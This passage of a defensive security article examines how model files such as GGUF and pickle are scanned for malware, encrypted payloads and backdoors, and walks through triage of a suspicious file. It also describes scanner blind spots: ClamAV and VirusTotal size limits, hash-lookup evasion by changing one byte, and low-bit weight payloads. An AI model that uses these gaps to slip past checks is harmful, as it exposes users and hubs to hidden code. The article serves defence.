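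Tests of statistical detectors are far from establishing such a low rate. To be 95% confident that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.02%, researchers would have to run it on about 15,000 clean models without a false alarm. Gilkarov and Dubin's smaller test set had five clean models. To stay below 0.02% per model, a detector that scores each of a model's 291 tensors separately could raise only one false alarm in about 1.5 million tensors. If the scores are normally distributed, that requires a threshold about five standard deviations from the mean.

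The count of five from Düzgün's scan is a minimum. Canary, a project that audits chat templates, found 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000, or about one in 5,400. Twenty of the 24 contained code that could run in a vulnerable loader. Canary's rate is about eight times that of Düzgün's scan, perhaps partly because Düzgün excluded security tests and research samples. Even at Canary's rate, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise more than 50 false alarms for each dangerous template it found.

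Exact rules such as byte accounting suit a hub better than statistical scores. Byte accounting checks whether a GGUF file has unexplained bytes after its last tensor, and chance doesn't affect the result. False alarms still occur, for example when a conversion tool leaves extra data behind, but every file from that tool fails in the same way, so one investigation explains them all and the hub can add an exception. Errors from a statistical score are scattered over unrelated models, so someone has to investigate each one. A statistical score also requires downloading the weights, which byte accounting does not.

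The same statistical detector can be useful on files already under suspicion. Suppose one in ten files from a certain account is malicious, and a detector catches 80% of them with a 1% false alarm rate. About 90% of its alerts would be real. If the detector were used on all GGUF repositories, it would catch about four of the five malicious ones but also flag 2,263 clean ones.

### What Hugging Face scans

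According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site runs every file in a repository through ClamAV, a free virus scanner, each time someone uploads a change. A file with no warning has not necessarily passed, because its scan may be pending or may have failed. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, provides the scanning for all public files on the site. Its signatures also cover dangerous instructions in pickle files, and ClamAV (2025) announced that version 1.5 would recognise some kinds of AI model files.

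ClamAV has size limits that matter for models. Its manual, as published by Arch Linux, gives a default limit of 100 megabytes per file and a technical maximum of 2 gigabytes. By default, ClamAV looks for embedded Windows programs only in files of up to 40 megabytes. It raises an alert about a file that exceeds its limits only if an administrator turns that alert on. Otherwise, it marks the file "OK", according to Open Build Service's *clamav document maxsize.patch*. The release notes for the latest version, which ClamAV (2026) published on 18 November, list no change to the limits.

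VirusTotal accepts files of at most 650 megabytes. VirusTotal's *Get a URL for uploading large files* adds that some engines time out on big files or do not scan them. These limits correspond to rather small models:

| Limit | File size | Weights in BF16 | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, search for embedded programs (default) | 40 MB | 20 million | 80 million |
| ClamAV, whole file (default) | 100 MB | 50 million | 200 million |
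| VirusTotal, upload | 650 MB | 325 million | 1.3 billion |
| ClamAV, whole file (maximum) | 2 GB | 1 billion | 4 billion |

Even at 4 bits per weight, the nine-billion-weight Mir2k model exceeds every limit in the table. Hugging Face could avoid ClamAV's maximum by scanning a large file in pieces, but its documentation page gives neither a size limit nor its settings. Snyder, a ClamAV developer, announced a separate tool for larger files, but it works by unpacking archives and disk images, and GGUF and safetensors files are neither.

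Since October 2025, Hugging Face has also shown VirusTotal results on its file pages. VirusTotal (2025) presents this as a way to see risks before downloading a file. Hugging Face explains that it looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal's database, without sending the file itself. A result therefore exists only if VirusTotal has already analysed an identical file, and it cannot have analysed a whole file above the upload limit. An attacker can also change one byte to get a new hash with no record.

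Besides its own pickle scan, Hugging Face shows results from Protect AI and JFrog. Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. It had covered 4.47 million model versions by 1 April 2025, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. At that scale, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean more than 44,000 false alarms. Code inside model files is often harmless, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes, so JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms by analysing the code it finds.

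Scanners can disagree about the same file. Promptfoo's *open sourcing modelaudit* describes a pickle from a model that reads handwritten digits. VirusTotal, JFrog and ModelScan reported no issue, ClamAV flagged it as suspicious, and ModelAudit reported a critical danger. The critical alert may well have been a false alarm, although Promptfoo counts it as a success for ModelAudit, its own tool. Promptfoo's evidence is that the pickle creates an ImageTokenizer object, a type that the user's own program has to define, but ordinary saved objects often look like this.

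Data files can also trigger virus warnings. In *Problems with automatic virus scanning using ClamAV*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, a user reports a warning for a file made by splitting a table of their own data. It is unclear from the post whether the warning was false, but the scanner may have matched a pattern in dense binary data.

### What the tools read inside a tensor

Most open-source scanners look for code and don't examine the weights. Among the main ones, according to ModelAudit's PyPI page, PickleScan and Fickling handle only pickles, while ModelScan also covers TensorFlow and some Keras files. ModelAudit has 44 scanners for different formats. It reports when it could read only part of a file, so that users don't mistake an unfinished scan for a clean result.

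| Tool | Main purpose | What it examines inside tensors |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware, dangerous pickles | Byte patterns, within its size limits |
| PickleScan, Fickling | Pickle instructions | Nothing |
| ModelScan | Code in pickle, TensorFlow and Keras files | Nothing |
| ModelAudit | Code, layout and metadata in many formats | Program markers in raw PyTorch files; unusual neurons in some formats |
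| assay | Layout, pickles, signatures | Optional statistics for each tensor |

One ModelAudit test is meant to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, by flagging neurons whose weights are unusually large or unlike those of their neighbours. The test does not cover GGUF files and is off by default for large language models. Its default threshold is three standard deviations. If the sizes of the neurons' weights follow a bell curve, about one neuron in a clean image classifier with 1,000 output neurons would exceed that threshold by chance. The test would also miss a payload hidden in the weights' low bits, because changing those bits hardly affects the size of any weight.

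The documentation for mlab-sh's *assay*, a small open-source scanner, includes an example of a false alarm. The tool gives firm verdicts on a file's layout but only "signals, not verdicts" on its weights. It calculates statistics for each layer, such as the total size of the weights and how heavy their tails are, and flags layers far from the median. It flagged two of the 12 layers in the official GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, although nobody had tampered with the model. The deviations were 6.0 and 7.3 times the median deviation between layers, above the tool's limit of 5.

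When the developers compared GPT-2 with a copy in which they had multiplied one matrix in layer 5 by four, the two flags disappeared and only layer 5 stood out. Comparing GPT-2 with DialoGPT, a version fine-tuned for conversation, raised no alarm because every layer had changed by a similar amount. These examples support using a reference copy wherever one exists. They don't show whether assay would notice hidden data, because multiplying a matrix by four changes it thousands of times as much as hiding a payload in the lowest 16 bits of its FP32 values would. Assay also doesn't yet calculate weight statistics for GGUF files in the common "k-quant" formats.

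None of these tools' documentation describes a test for encrypted data in the low bits of the weights, so a clean report from all of them is very weak evidence that a file contains no such payload.

### Triage of an unknown file

Suppose a company wants to use a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights. An unknown account offers it only as a GGUF file in Q8_0 format, 7,164,098,688 bytes long. An examiner downloads the whole repository to an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access keys, records the hash of every file, and keeps an untouched copy. Isolation also limits the damage if a malicious file exploits the scanner. ClamAV 1.5.5 fixed ten security flaws, several of which could let a crafted file crash the scanner or corrupt its memory.

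The examiner starts with the cheap, exact checks and opens nothing in an ordinary loader:

| Check | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and known hashes | None | The file's origin is unconfirmed |
| Other files in the repository | Text and settings only | No Python code or pickle to read |
| Metadata and tensor table | Alignment 32; 291 tensors with the expected names and shapes | No declared tensor is surplus |
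| Chat template | Identical to the original maker's | No extractor in the template |
| Byte accounting | Tensor data should end at byte 7,161,098,688 | 3,000,000 bytes belong to nothing |

The last result is enough to quarantine the file, so nobody may load it or copy it to another machine. The examiner copies the surplus into a separate file and looks for known markers, but finds none. Common decompression methods fail, and the chi-square statistic is 251, close to the 255 expected of random bytes. The block is therefore encrypted, compressed in some unusual way, or random filler. The examiner can reject the file without finding out which, and should report the repository to the hub.

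If the surplus had been 3,000,000 zeros from a known conversion tool, rebuilding the file without them would have been enough. If it had contained a Windows program, the examiner would also have needed to ask whether anyone in the company had already used the model, because deleting the model would not remove a program that had already run. ThreatRoundup advises anyone who finds traces of the Mir2k trojan on a computer to treat that computer as compromised and change saved passwords from another device.

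Rebuilding the file would also remove the 3,000,000 surplus encrypted bytes, since the new file would contain only the declared metadata and tensors. But whoever added those bytes could also have altered the weights or trained the model to misbehave, and rebuilding would fix neither. Unless this model is irreplaceable, the company should look for another or fine-tune Meta's original itself.

If byte accounting had found nothing, the examiner would have moved on to the tensors. In Q8_0, negative scales, long runs of zero scales with nonzero integers, or many values of −128 would be reasons to quarantine the file until someone found the tool that produced them. A suspicious score on one statistical test would be weaker evidence, and the examiner should run the same test on several clean models from the same converter before acting on it. If the file claimed to be an unmodified Llama 2, the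 examiner could convert Meta's release and use that copy instead.

A fine-tuned model with no reference copy could pass every test and still contain a payload that no test can find. The company could then sanitise the file by shuffling the neurons and converting the model to a smaller format, check that it still performs well, and sign the result. It would also need to test the model's behaviour and keep the model away from passwords, command lines and the open internet. For low-risk uses under those restrictions, it may be reasonable to accept the file without sanitising it.

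A scanning error or incomplete scan at any stage counts as a failed check. Acceptance applies only to the files whose hashes the examiner recorded, because an automatic update could introduce a change like Mir2k's new templates. ThreatRoundup recommends scanning models before they reach an internal registry and loading them with a reviewed chat template instead of the one inside the file.
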